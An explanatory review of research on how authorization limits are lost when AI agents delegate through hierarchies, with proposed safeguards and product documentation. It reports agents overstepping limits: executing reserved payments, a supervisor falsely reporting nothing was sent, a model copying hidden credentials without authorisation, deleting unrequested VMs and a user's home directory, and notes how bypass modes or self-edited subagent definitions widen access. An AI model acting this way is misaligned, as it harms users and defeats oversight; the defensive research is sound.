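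| Arrangement | Tasks with every required step done | Tasks with a reserved action carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 85.1% | 0.4% |
| Peer networks | 86.1% | 0.7% |
| All hierarchies | 97.1% | 11.7% |
| One level of supervisors | 93.9% | 2.7% |
| Two levels, generic roles | 98.1% | 11.7% |
| Three levels | 98.6% | 19.8% |

Eight peers carried out a reserved action in about 0.6% of tasks, while a three-level tree that also had eight workers did so in 19.8%, so the number of workers doesn't explain the difference. The last level of supervisors is a particularly poor trade-off, since it raised the completion rate by half a percentage point and the violation rate by eight points.

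Xu and colleagues attribute the gap to restatement of the user's request. A peer that receives the request acts on it directly, but in a hierarchy every worker with tools receives a restated version. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026) cites independent support for this, a finance benchmark by Li and Wang on which the loss of policy facts rose from 0% with a single agent to 85% with an orchestrator and a subagent.

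But restatement can't be the whole explanation. A second language model judged whether the constraint had been lost in the handoffs of each run. With Gemini 3.1 Pro in three-level trees, a reserved action took place in 23.0% of tasks, but the judge found a lost constraint in only 1.0%. Compared with human readers, the judge missed about one loss in six, which is far too few to explain the difference. So in most of these violations, the limit seems to have reached the workers, and an agent violated it anyway.

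Two other differences between the arrangements could explain that. Agents in the three-level trees made about 69 tool calls per task, against about six for a single agent, so they had many more chances to overstep. Workers in the trees were also told to complete their assignment end to end and use all relevant tools, and supervisors were told to look for useful tools they had not yet called before finishing. The peers' prompts had no such instructions. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that depth rises together with the number of handoffs and tool calls, and they attribute the effect to the combination. A company that used the same tree with more cautious prompts might see fewer violations.

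### Where the limit gets lost

The judge also located the handoff at which each lost constraint first weakened or disappeared. This was the first handoff in 88.2% of cases, and in 71.9% even in three-level trees. Deeper trees therefore still usually lost the limit at the first handoff, which left more downstream agents able to act without it.

This finding depends heavily on one model. Three-quarters of the located losses came from the two configurations led by GPT-5.6 Sol. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, only 52.7% of losses happened at the first handoff. For Qwen3.7 Plus, the paper's main results imply about 55 losses, but its breakdown by handoff lists 733. Excluding Qwen hardly changes the overall share of losses at the first handoff, so it still makes sense for a fleet with a Sol-like orchestrator to compare the Coordinator's first message with the original request before anyone acts on it.

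Asking a supervisor to mention the limit isn't enough to preserve it. In MasDrift, supervisors had to fill in a form each time they handed work down, with a heading for the user's authorisation boundary. They still failed to pass on the constraint, sometimes because they sent no message at all.

In one run, a school had asked a clinic for a child's immunisation record, and the user told the agents to prepare it for a nurse to review before anything was sent. The chief supervisor passed this on correctly, but the first team supervisor forwarded an empty message to its two workers. Each worker inferred the goal from the information it still had and sent the record to the school. The other team received the instruction not to send the record and stopped after drafting it. The chief supervisor then reported that nothing had been sent, although the record had already gone out twice. Such a false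 report also removes the clinic's best chance of noticing the mistake.

### Specialised roles did not reliably help

If roles kept agents within their limits, the teams with specialised roles should have overstepped less often. The two-level trees allow a direct comparison, because Xu and colleagues ran them with both generic and specialised agents:

| Model | Generic agents | Specialised roles |
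|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 15.7% | 20.7% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 14.5% | 18.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 7.7% | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19.3% | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Sol lead with Nano below | 32.0% | 25.3% |

Three configurations got worse, two improved and one stayed the same. The average over all six was about 15% in both cases. In the four-peer networks, violations were so rare that the small differences mean little.

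One of the specialised workers was even a compliance worker, whose prompt told it to check the work against the stated constraints and report any violations. Its position at the bottom of the tree probably limited what it could do, because it relied on its supervisor to pass on the constraints, and the worker beside it could act without waiting for its verdict. The roles were also only descriptions in prompts, so the experiment is evidence against role text as a safeguard, but it doesn't test roles enforced by withholding tools. A compliance role would be more useful if it received the original request and if reserved actions required its approval.

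### A strong lead with weak workers

Companies have a financial reason to let an expensive model plan and cheaper ones carry out the work. In the mixed configuration, GPT-5.6 Sol led the team, and GPT-5.4 Nano filled every other position. The shares of tasks with a reserved action were:

| Levels of supervisors | All Sol | Sol lead, Nano below | All Nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.0% | 2.7% | 6.0% |
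| Two | 1.5% | 32.0% | 7.7% |
| Three | 1.0% | 39.5% | 15.3% |

Sol often dropped the constraint when it restated a task. Across all team arrangements, the judge found this loss in 44.7% of Sol's runs, compared with 1.2% of Nano's. When the workers also ran on Sol, they usually held back even without the instruction, but Nano workers didn't. Xu and colleagues conclude that testing a model alone reveals little about a team it leads, because Sol's restraint as a worker had hidden how often it dropped the constraint when delegating.

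The table suggests that a strong lead and weak workers aren't enough to cause the problem. With one level of supervisors, Sol delegated straight to Nano workers and lost the constraint in 57.0% of runs, but only 2.7% of tasks had a violation, fewer than with Nano throughout. Violations rose sharply when Nano supervisors were added between Sol and the workers. The immunisation run, which used this mix, shows how a weak supervisor can drop a limit that the lead had stated correctly. If that is the main cause, using a better model in the middle layer or removing the layer would help. The all-Sol figures also need some caution, because the published token totals and loss counts both fit 200 tasks per arrangement, not 600.

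A separate case also suggests that the worker's own restraint matters. *The Missing Boundary* (September 2026) reports that two models faced the same moderation task after a summary had dropped a restriction. Both drafted the same recommendation, but one saved it and requested approval, while the other suspended five accounts.

### A limit that only single-agent tests can see

MasDrift's 0.4% for single agents may not be enough reason to trust an agent working alone. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found much higher rates in another benchmark, but it uses "authorization drift" for a different failure, in which an agent widens its own access because the extra access looks useful. For example, an agent asked to draft a follow-up email already has the contact record it needs, but also searches a manager's mailbox for background.

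The benchmark has 648 tasks, each with a legitimate route and a tempting shortcut. Of the 13 models tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the five Qwen models each completed at least 90% of their runs and overstepped in 43% to 61% of them. The Llama models overstepped in at most 17% of runs but completed far fewer. Overstepping was usually avoidable, since for 86% of the tasks analysed, at least one run finished the task without it.

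These rates can't be compared directly with MasDrift's, because every MasDrift request included an explicit limit, whereas Cao and colleagues put bait in every task and left many limits to professional norms. In a human check of 20 of their tasks, only 70% had a workable legitimate route, so some of the overstepping may have been hard to avoid. Plausibly, a single agent mostly respects a limit it has just read but often misses one it has to infer, as a worker must when its handoff omits the limit.

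Cao and colleagues compared a bare model with a framework that separates planning from execution, though they didn't test delegation to subagents. With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the framework cut overstepping from 61% to 8% of runs, but among the runs that stayed within bounds, the share that completed the task fell from 94% to 23%.

### How a requirement becomes a remark

A handoff can mention a limit without making clear that it is binding. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, studied tasks in which something blocked an action, such as a missing security approval for sending a document to a supplier. A reviewer had correctly identified the blocker in all 1,296 runs. A model then wrote a specified type of handoff, and an executor chose an action after seeing the handoff but not the full policy. In one example, the handoff described the missing approval as a formality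 to complete later. The executor acknowledged that the approval was missing but still asked to send the document.

| What the handoff did | Blocker lost its force | Executor chose a forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Carried the blocker forward unchanged | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Summarised it but kept the fixed fields | 27.8% | 0.0% |
| Cited a similar earlier case | 38.3% | 24.2% |
| Put the plan before the blocker | 65.3% | 29.2% |
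| Summarised it over several handoffs | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Repeated that the risk was low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Left the approval to the next agent | 76.7% | 60.8% |

Repeated summaries damaged more handoffs, but leaving the approval to the next agent was the most dangerous. This is probably because a vague summary may leave an executor unsure, while a note that somebody else will handle the approval gives it a reason to continue.

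The table doesn't show how often real fleets write such handoffs, because the researchers prescribed them. They also told the executor to treat the handoff as authoritative and caveats as non-blocking, which makes a weakened blocker more likely to fail. Even so, across all conditions, GPT-5.4-mini never chose a forbidden action, while one configuration of DeepSeek V4 Pro did in 58.3% of runs.

Sun and colleagues took 64 handoffs, most of them damaged, and ran each through two executor set-ups. Without help, the executors chose a forbidden action in 85.2% of runs. Restoring the full description of the blocker reduced this to zero. Telling the executor to check for authorisation reduced it to 1.6%, but 95.3% of the handoffs stayed damaged. If a fleet reassigns the work, the next agent to read the same handoff may not have that instruction.

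The wording of the repair also matters. In a related test with fresh handoffs, adding only a clear stop label cut the rate of forbidden actions from 81.2% to zero, while adding only the name of the missing approval left it at 73.4%. A handoff to the Payer about the finance manager's batch should therefore include an instruction not to pay yet, rather than just a note that her approval is outstanding.

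Handoffs can also make an unapproved action appear approved. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, simulated a sales team in which a finance manager was personally inclined to support an 18% discount that the pricing committee had not approved. As information passed through summaries and the customer database, the manager's support could be misreported as approval. In 38 of 150 runs, the final email to the customer misstated whether the discount had been approved or submitted for approval.

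An agent can do the same to itself when it replaces a long history with a summary and continues from it. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) found permissions that the record didn't support in 0.1% of one open-weight model's summaries and 1.3% of another's. These permissions are rare but can have a large effect. In a set of 120 runs, replacing the false approvals with neutral text cut unauthorised actions from 24 to 7. Chu planned this comparison after seeing earlier results, and the drop was smaller in a later set, from 17 to 11 of 48.

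### Return to the request or carry the limit along

Software can enforce the finance manager's condition only after something has turned it into rules. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that a plain request states a goal but doesn't define the permitted operations, recipients or period in a form that a machine can check. Both of Xu and colleagues' defences therefore start with a separate model that reads the user's request and the list of tools, then writes one rule for each tool. Each rule sets a scope, such as this week's invoices, and a stage: allowed now, allowed after approval, or never.

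The defence called Source keeps this policy outside the team. Whenever an agent calls a tool, the software does the following:

1. It finds the rule for that tool in the original policy.
2. It compares the call with the rule's scope and gives it a level ρ: 0 if it matches, 1 if that is uncertain, and 2 if it doesn't match.
3. It looks up the rule's stage ζ: 0 for now, 1 for after approval, and 2 for never.
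4. It takes max(ρ, ζ). At 0 it allows the call, at 1 it asks the user, and at 2 it refuses.

In the supplier task, drafting the batch scores 0, so it goes ahead. Issuing a payment scores at least 1, so the software asks the user first, regardless of what the supervisors told the worker.

Chain applies the same calculation to a policy that is passed along with the work. At every handoff, a model receives the inherited policy, the subtask and the recipient's role, but not the user's request, and proposes a narrower policy for the recipient. Ordinary code copies all the old restrictions and discards any proposal that would loosen them, so the attenuation theorem applies.

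| Model | Reserved actions: none / Source / Chain | Tasks completed: none / Source / Chain |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 9.5% / 5.1% / 0.0% | 94.0% / 94.7% / 87.5% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 8.6% / 3.1% / 0.0% | 94.9% / 93.0% / 65.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 5.2% / 2.0% / 0.0% | 90.1% / 91.2% / 85.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% / 5.2% / 0.2% | 84.5% / 80.4% / 73.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.6% / 0.4% / 0.0% | 94.7% / 93.5% / 86.7% |
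| Sol lead with Nano below | 12.5% / 2.0% / 0.0% | 94.2% / 89.7% / 57.9% |

Chain stopped nearly every violation but lowered completion by up to 36.3 points. Delegating agents couldn't foresee which tools later work would need, so they narrowed the policy too far, and the software blocked up to 54.5% of the calls the task required. Attenuation keeps authority within the original grant but doesn't guarantee that agents receive as much as they need.

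Source is probably stronger than it looks in the table. The experiment had no live user, so a stub approved every request for confirmation and the reserved action then went ahead. When the researchers replayed the runs with every confirmation refused, violations fell to 0.1% or less in all six configurations. Completion fell by at most about one further point, except with Sol, where it fell by 5.8. Agents couldn't change their plans after a refusal in the replay, so a real team might lose less completion. The two sets of results represent a user who approves everything and one who refuses everything. A finance manager who clicks through 300 confirmations at the end of the month would be closer to the user who approves everything.

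Some designs that send permissions along with a task may still work, despite the result for Chain. In another of Ma and colleagues' simulations, an agent asked a more privileged specialist for personnel information on someone else's behalf. The specialist could have checked what that person was allowed to see but never did, and restricted data reached a person who lacked permission to see it in 70 of 90 runs. After the researchers made the software carry the person's permissions through the delegation, no restricted data leaked in 20 runs, and the agents still answered every request. This was a small test of one implementation, but it probably did better than Chain because no model rewrote the permissions on the way.

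### New agents become new recipients

A limit on who may read something can fail in a similar way when a fleet grows. In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026) ran 485 scenarios from business, finance, healthcare and law in which one agent legitimately held confidential information. They compared the original pairs of agents with larger arrangements and measured whether the information reached any of the added agents.

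In runs without an adversary, it did so in 35.3% of scenarios with one coordinator and six workers, in about 45% with peer networks, and in 49.9% with a seven-agent hierarchy. The highest figure across all conditions tested was 52.2%. The share of scenarios with any unauthorised disclosure stayed between 60.6% and 62.8%, however the agents were arranged. A company that tracked only this share would have seen almost no change, although the information was reaching different agents.

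The comparison starts from 0% for the original pairs because a pair has no added agents, and the study defines every added agent as unauthorised. The evidence is how often agents actually forwarded the information, which depended on more than how the agents were connected. Added agents received it in 9% to 12% of scenarios with Gemini 3.7 Flash and in 57% to 66% with GPT-5-mini.

The results also differed by software framework. In the hierarchical runs where the information had to pass through an intermediate agent to reach a new one, Ogundoyin and Ikram found that it arrived 60.3% of the time with LangGraph and 2.8% with AutoGen. LangGraph keeps shared state that later agents can read, while AutoGen's agents have to repeat the information in successive messages. That may explain the gap, although the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. If this explanation is right, agents that drop details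 when relaying messages can stop a secret from spreading, as well as lose a prohibition.

The proposed remedy, RECONS, checks who is about to receive a piece of information and alters it only if that recipient is not allowed to have it. It cut the share of unauthorised occurrences that remained readable from 96.7% to 29.3%. Removing everything sensitive cut the share to 28.3%, but preserved only 20.5% of the legitimate disclosures, compared with 94.1% for RECONS. The legitimate cases came from only ten scenarios, so the advantage is less certain than the size of the gap suggests. Nearly all the remaining leaks were items that the detector missed. It would be safer to store supplier bank details where only the Payer's tool can read them than to rely on catching them in messages.

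### What this means for a fleet that reorganises

Suppose the invoices pile up and the Coordinator puts two team leaders between itself and the workers. Nobody gains a tool, and every rule in S₀ stays the same. But the finance manager's condition is now restated twice before it reaches the Payer, so it could be lost or changed, and two more agents may receive the suppliers' bank details. A comparison of permissions before and after would show no difference. A fleet should therefore treat a new layer or recipient as a change that can affect its limits, and test the new arrangement with a forbidden request before using it for real payments.

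None of these experiments shows how much worse a fleet becomes when it changes structure partway through a task, because the researchers fixed each arrangement before work began and then compared the results. A mid-task change could do more harm, for example if the only agent that had read the original request leaves. It could also help, if the Coordinator goes back to that request to brief the new agents.

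Source should survive such a change better than most safeguards, because its rules refer to tools, scopes and stages, not to who reports to whom. For the same reason, it can't enforce separation of duties. If the request allows the fleet to approve invoices, Source has no rule that distinguishes the agent that prepared invoice 212 from any other.

The request can also change while agents are still working from old handoffs. If the finance manager bans payments to one supplier at noon, the briefing a Payer received at eleven won't include the ban. Li and colleagues propose storing each constraint as a signed record with a version number, and refusing any critical action based on an outdated version. The Payer would then have to fetch the current rules before it could pay. Their guarantee assumes that every critical action passes through the check, and that the software can determine what the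 action will do.

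## What a permission attaches to when agents change

The Payer that read a briefing at eleven may be a different agent by noon, even if the rest of the fleet still calls it the Payer. Suppose the fleet replaces it with a coordinating agent and two subagents, as the automatic splits in *Autonomous Topology Mutation* do. The coordinating agent, here called the Lead, keeps the Payer's name and address. One subagent, the Checker, looks up suppliers' bank details, and the other, the Sender, makes the transfers. The company had permitted one agent to pay invoices of up to €5,000. Which of the three agents, if any, may now pay invoices depends on what that permission belongs to.

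### Five possible bearers

| The permission belongs to | Authority that persists unnoticed | Legitimate work that stops |
|---|---|---|
| The Payer role | The Lead can pay, although nobody has assessed it | The Sender can't pay if the role allows only one holder |
| The agent's name | The Lead inherits everything the old Payer could do | The Sender can't pay under its own name |
| The task of paying invoice 212 | The Checker can pay too, because it works on the same task | A corrected payment, once the task has ended |
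| The session | All three can pay until the session closes | An invoice that the bank returns a week later |
| The finance manager | Any agent acting for her can do whatever she can | Every payment, if she leaves the company |

It makes sense to attach a limit to a role, because a role should outlast its holder. The ban on approving one's own invoices should bind a replacement as soon as it takes over the role. A permission is different, because the company may have granted it after testing the old Payer, and those tests are little evidence about the Lead.

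An agent could also be identified by its contents rather than its name. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, compare several ways of doing this. A permission bound to a hash, a short code computed from the agent's whole state, lapses when a single byte changes, so the Payer would lose it by saving a note about a supplier. Binding the permission to the agent's list of tools is too permissive, because if the Lead keeps the old Payer's tools, the permission survives even if the model, prompt and subagents are all new.

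If the permission belongs to the user, the software may not be able to tell her from her agents. Ibrahim and Li (2026) argue in *Overlaying Governance* that agents should never impersonate users. Each agent needs its own identity and may act only under a user's delegation, so the software checks both who is calling and what the user delegated. The user could then delegate payments to the Sender and only lookups to the Checker.

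This attaches the permission to the delegation itself, a record that connects a user, an agent, a piece of work and some conditions. Ibrahim and Li's examples of conditions include expiry after ten seconds and use only on secure hardware. The record has to last longer than any one session. A session or task number can't replace it, as Mishra and Sharad (2026) explain in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*. Subagents open their own sessions, a retry opens another, and a number alone doesn't record that the Sender got its authority through the Lead.

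The fleet also has to make this record as each action happens, because no one can reconstruct it from ordinary logs afterwards. If the finance manager and the sales director have both delegated payments to the Sender, the bank's log looks the same whichever of them a transfer was for. Mishra and Sharad prove that this problem is general. Their worked example doesn't illustrate it, because the two readings of a log that they present as different assign the same actions to the same delegations, but the proof doesn't depend on the example. They propose a gateway that labels each tool call with its delegation as the call happens. An auditor can then find everything the Lead and its subagents did for the finance manager, but can't tell from the labels whether she would have wanted it.

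### Authority that follows need, under a ceiling

A delegation still leaves open how much change it should survive, and how much the agent may do at each moment. Zhang and Zhang's proposal, from July 2026, fixes three things when the user issues a grant:

- a ceiling B, the set of effects that the grant can ever allow
- an initial active authority P₀, which lies within B
- a transition envelope, a list of the kinds of change that the grant survives

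For the old Payer, B might be payments of up to €5,000 to approved suppliers, and P₀ might be payments of up to €1,000. The envelope might include new notes in memory but not new subagents. In that case, the swap suspends the grant before the next payment, even though no agent has asked to pay more than before. If the envelope includes subagents, the grant continues, and each subagent receives only the authority for its own part of the work.

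Active authority may shrink at any time, but it may grow only on evidence that the grant specifies. In both cases a monitor outside the agent's control cuts the proposed authority off at the ceiling:

Pₜ = Pₜᵖʳᵒᵖ ∩ B

A proposal to pay up to €9,000 therefore leaves the Payer with €5,000 at most. For any action a that the monitor admits when the agent is in state Sₜ, Zhang and Zhang prove that

Eff(Sₜ, a) ⊆ Req(a) ⊆ Pₜ ⊆ B

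Here Eff is what the action actually does, and Req is the set of effects the monitor checked. As long as every effect passes through the monitor, the agent's effects stay under the ceiling no matter how the agent changes.

The first inclusion is the hard one to secure, and Zhang and Zhang construct a case in which it fails. The software around a coding agent loads a network tool without notifying the monitor, and a permitted test run then sends its output to an outside server. The monitor applies its rules correctly but uses outdated information about the agent, so the agent can repeat the leak without limit.

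The ceiling should not depend on a list of the agent's capabilities, because a fleet can lengthen the list. If a new tool raised the ceiling, an agent could raise its own limit by installing one. Zhang and Zhang also object that a task's needs can change while the list stays the same. A coding agent that moves from testing its code to publishing it now has to change a remote repository, yet its model, instructions and tools are identical. The same happens when a Payer finishes drafting a batch and is about to send it. This second objection is a reason to tie the active authority to the phase of the work, since a fixed ceiling doesn't change between phases either.

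The permission ceiling can't be based on what the agent needs either. The agent's own plan determines its needs, so an attacker who changes the plan also changes the needs.

Evidence can still change an agent's limit within the ceiling. Companies often want to give an agent more freedom as it proves itself, and in this model a clean record could raise the Payer's limit from €1,000 to €5,000. But if the agent can produce the evidence itself, the lower limit offers no security against an attacker. Suppose fifty payments without a complaint unlock the higher limit. A manipulated Payer can make fifty harmless payments and then a fraudulent one for €5,000, so the company has to plan for a loss of that size from the first day. A tighter guarantee requires evidence the agent can't manufacture, such as a person's signature or an independent audit.

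Gradual promotion may still reduce damage from ordinary mistakes, but it needs a rule that withdraws unused authority, because otherwise the Payer's limit can only rise. Even with such a rule, the ceiling remains the only guaranteed bound, since an agent can regain authority the same way it first earned it.

The proposal is a formal model and includes no measurements of how often it would suspend useful work. It also leaves the company to choose the ceiling. Because the theorem covers each effect separately, an agent allowed to read bank details and send messages could leak the details without exceeding its ceiling.

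### Permissions that outlast consent

A permission can become outdated even if the agent stays the same, because the user's wishes change. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, survey systems whose behaviour depends on what they stored in earlier sessions, including memories, credentials and unfinished commitments. Unlike an agent that resets after every task, an always-on agent can act on last month's permission, for instance when a cached credential still gives access long after the user meant it to lapse. Across the survey's 435 works, Ding and colleagues find more research on accumulating and retrieving this material than on governing it or giving it up.

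They propose examining each stored item for, among other things, the authority it carries, who may use it, where it came from and whether anyone can undo its effects. They also name properties that should hold throughout an item's life, including that a deletion reaches whatever the system derived from the deleted item. In the swap, if the Lead has passed the old Payer's bank token to the Sender, deleting the Lead's copy leaves the Sender's copy in place.

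OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) describes a real case of stored access. A user asked GPT-5.6 Sol to keep a processing pipeline running, but a remote job could not read its cloud files. The model searched hidden credential caches on the local machine, copied an access-token file and two cache files to the remote host, and restarted the job. The user had not authorised it to find credentials or move them between machines. Checking only whether the credentials were valid would not have caught this unauthorised use.

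Expiry is the simplest protection, because the permission ends without anyone having to remember to revoke it. Zhu's leases work this way. Revocation ends a permission early, when something has changed. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* lists a finished task, a new prompt or model, a removed tool and a suspected attack among the reasons to revoke. It also recommends fresh approval when an agent gains tools or delegates to subagents, which would cover the swap. Its scheme lets a company suspend or retire an agent without deleting the records of what it did.

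How quickly revocation takes effect depends on the credential. An API key is a plain secret that works for anyone who holds it, and companies tend to revoke such keys by hand and irregularly. OAuth, a common standard for letting one program act for a user of another, uses tokens. Ibrahim and Li note that the contents of these tokens stay fixed after they are issued. If the bank's software checks only a token's signature and expiry time, it will accept a revoked token until the token expires.

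If a token is valid from 10:00 to 11:00 and a finance manager revokes it at 10:05, a Sender that pays 30 invoices an hour could still pay 27 before the token expires. With five-minute tokens, it could pay two or three at most. The software could instead check a central register before every transfer, which removes most of the delay before a revocation takes effect but halts all payments when the register is down.

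The delay is harder to control when several companies are involved. *Authorization Architectures* treats how quickly partners learn of a revocation as an unsolved problem. Zhang and Zhang also leave open how revocation should reach an agent's descendants, and when a descendant counts as a new agent that needs its own grant.

### What subagents inherit in coding products

The main coding agents largely attach permissions to the session. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a subagent inherits the current sandbox policy, according to the product's documentation page *Subagents*. A developer can define a narrower agent, such as a reviewer that may only read files. But Codex gives each new subagent the choices the user has made during the session, even if the subagent's own file sets different defaults. One of those choices is `--yolo`, which turns off both approvals and the sandbox. A reviewer defined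 as read-only could therefore start with full access.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works similarly. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, its built-in subagents inherit the parent's permission rules, though most get fewer tools. Developers who build agents with Anthropic's software kit can list the tools for each subagent. If they leave the list out, the subagent "inherits every tool available to subagents", according to documentation quoted in Kelly's *Subagent Permissions Are Inherited by Default*. Anthropic also warns that when the parent runs in a mode that skips permission checks or approves actions automatically, every subagent inherits that mode. If the Lead ran in such a mode, the Checker could send money even though it only has to look up account numbers.

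Users may not know that a new subagent exists. According to OpenAI's page, Codex starts subagents only on explicit request, but *Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a newer "proactive" mode in which Codex starts them when delegation looks useful. Each subagent still inherits the sandbox policy. By default, Codex allows six open agent threads and one level of subagents below the main agent.

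Administrators can rule out the riskiest settings. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* shows a configuration that permits only reading or writing within a workspace, so nobody can choose full access. In Claude Code, an administrator can disable the mode that bypasses permission checks, forbid the tool that starts subagents, and supply subagent definitions that override a user's definitions of the same name. Anthropic states that a rule denying a tool applies even in bypass mode. A company's own approval script can't approve a command that Claude Code recognises as deleting the user's home directory.

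A running agent can change some of these settings. Claude Code stores subagent definitions as files, and a user can ask Claude to write or edit them. The session usually detects the change within seconds, and the next subagent uses the new definition. Anthropic notes that in bypass mode, Claude Code skips permission prompts even for writes to the protected `.claude` folder, which holds a project's definitions. An agent in that mode could give the next Checker a longer list of tools. Official definitions don't fully prevent this, because they override only definitions with the same name, and the agent could choose a new name. A rule in the administrator's settings that denies the payment tool is safer, because it applies whatever the subagent's name.

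Until April 2026, Codex users had to choose between frequent requests for approval and full access. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a third option, in which a separate agent approves or denies actions that cross the sandbox boundary. This is a modest form of separation of duties, and it does not protect a user who has turned off both the sandbox and the review.

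### A deleted home directory

On 10 July 2026, the day after the GPT-5.6 models' release, the investor Matt Shumer reported that Codex had deleted most of the files in his Mac's home directory. According to the AI Incident Database's summary of his account, *Incident 1671*, GPT-5.6 Sol was doing a clean-up task in a high-autonomy mode called Ultra. A subagent assigned to review the work misread `$HOME`, the variable that holds the location of the user's personal folder, and ran a command that deletes a folder and everything in it. Shumer stopped the command after it had deleted many files. Xu and colleagues add that the clean-up was supposed to cover only one project directory.

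Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI responded that the company had investigated "a handful of reports" of deleted files, in a statement that Willison (2026) quoted on 16 July. He said the deletions most commonly happened when full access was on and neither the sandbox nor auto-review was in use. The model had tried to redefine `$HOME` as a temporary directory and deleted the real one by mistake. Sottiaux called this undesirable even when a user has deliberately switched the protections off, and promised more safeguards and a post-mortem, according to Techzine. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026) reported a fix on 20 August.

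OpenAI had warned of similar behaviour in its system card two weeks before the incident. In simulations of OpenAI's own coding work, GPT-5.6 Sol took seriously objectionable actions more often than GPT-5.5, although the rates stayed low. In one example, a user authorised the deletion of three named virtual machines (computers simulated in software). The model couldn't find them, so it ran the clean-up on three others without asking, and work on one of them may have been lost. As in the incident, the model had access to more than the request covered.

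If Shumer's session had full access, as in most of the cases OpenAI examined, the review subagent could delete every file he owned, although it didn't need that access to review a clean-up. This fits OpenAI's documentation, which says that subagents inherit the session's permissions. Xu and colleagues write that the user's request had never authorised this access, while Sottiaux describes full access as a mode that users turn on. Both can be true, because full access is set for a whole session and a request covers only one task. If the permission had been tied to the task, it would have covered one project folder, and a sandbox could have blocked the command whatever `$HOME` contained.

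The incident is weaker evidence about subagents specifically. Sottiaux's explanation doesn't mention them, and a single agent with the same access could have made the same mistake. Xu and colleagues present the incident as an example of a limit lost in delegation, but a subagent that had been told the limit could still have misread `$HOME`. The details of what the subagent did come from Shumer's report, and researchers can't calculate a failure rate from a handful of cases among an unknown number of sessions. To find out whether inheritance adds its own risk, they would have to run the same clean-up jobs with and without subagents, inside and outside a sandbox, and count the deletions beyond the project folder.
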